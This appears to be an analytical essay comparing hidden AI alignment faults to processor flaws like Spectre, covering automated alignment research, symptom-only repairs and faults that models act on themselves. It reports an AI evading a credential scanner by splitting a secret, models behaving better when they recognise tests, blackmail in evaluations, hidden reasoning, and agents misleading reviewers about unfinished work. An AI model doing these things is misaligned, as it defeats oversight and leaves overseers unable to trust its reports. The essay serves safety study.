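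In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model whose weights anyone can download. A trial took about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Experienced researchers had also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the humans could not.

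In both projects, people chose the failures in advance. Search that takes little effort makes a known kind of fault much less likely to survive many releases, but it helps less with a kind that nobody has described.

### Counting generations

The number of generations exposed to a fault is its latent period divided by the time between releases. The intervals here are only illustrative:

- A processor fault hidden for 22 years, with a new generation every two years, affects 11 generations.
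- An AI fault hidden for four years, with a new model every four months, affects 12.

An AI fault could pass through as many generations as Spectre did in less than a fifth of the time. If we count only the seven years for which researchers confirmed Meltdown by testing, the number of processor generations falls to 3.5.

The latent period depends on how hard people search for the fault. In a simple model where finding it takes a fixed 20 researcher-years of relevant work, the latent period in years is 20 divided by the number of researcher-years spent on that work each year.

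| Researcher-years of search per year | Share that could reveal the fault | Time between releases | Latent period | Generations exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 4 months | 4 years | 12 |
| 50 | All | 4 months | About 5 months | 1.2 |
| 50 | One-tenth | 4 months | 4 years | 12 |
| 50 | All | 1 month | About 5 months | 4.8 |

With ten times as much searching, a fault that would have stayed hidden for 12 generations would stay hidden for about one, but the gain disappears if only a tenth of that work could reveal the fault. Many people studied processors before 2017, for example, but few tried to read kernel memory through speculative execution. A fault also stays hidden for more generations when releases are faster, even if researchers find it just as quickly.

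AI research has many more people than processor security had, as well as cheap experiments and open-weight models. Large amounts of automated search could make the second row the usual case for known kinds of failure. For an unknown kind, nobody knows how much work it would take to find or what share of current research could reveal it. The count is also a poor measure of harm, since a fault in one widely used model can do more harm than the same fault in ten models that few people use.

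### Repairs that remove only the symptom

A developer can retrain a model in months, while a faulty chip may stay in use for years. Quick retraining limits the damage after a fault is discovered, provided it removes the cause.

Kutasov and colleagues tried several fixes for the blackmail problem on an older Claude model. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations like the tests, which cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, and the researchers warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

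Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from those cases, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the fault was gone. Intel had a similar problem in 2019, when it blocked the RIDL team's demonstration programs but small changes to them produced new leaks.

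Another repair generalised better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Although these conversations looked quite unlike the tests, training on them reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of test-like examples, and the model also did best in a broader audit. Chen and colleagues' agents likewise found methods that worked on hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger, as long as the agents had to improve scores on several different benchmarks. Methods tuned on one benchmark did not generalise.

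Such successes may not be typical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, even documents about well-behaved AIs made little difference in realistic tests. After a narrow repair, a known fault can go unnoticed again because the symptom people were watching for is gone.

### A fault that acts without an attacker

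The most important difference from processors is that a capable model might act on its own fault, whereas a chip with the Spectre fault does no harm until someone attacks it. OpenAI's internal model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential. Although no outsider had told it to, the model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole credential.

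Such actions can shorten the latent period by producing symptoms. OpenAI could easily tell what had happened because the model explained it in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning. Such explanations are becoming less reliable as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions.

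A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test, which a processor with the Spectre fault cannot do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers responded by altering its internal activity to suppress that awareness during an audit.

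This also weakens the case for automated search, because a system built on the same design as the model it checks may share the fault and overlook it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents that ask other agents to review their work, and sometimes word the request in a way that produces a less critical review. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that an agent had finished work it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

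Engineers could spend months preparing defences against Spectre because the fault did nothing by itself. If a model acts on its fault, the first sign of the fault may be the harm it causes. Developers can then learn from releases only if that first harm is small enough to recover from, so OpenAI's limits on who could use its model mattered as much as the tests it added afterwards.
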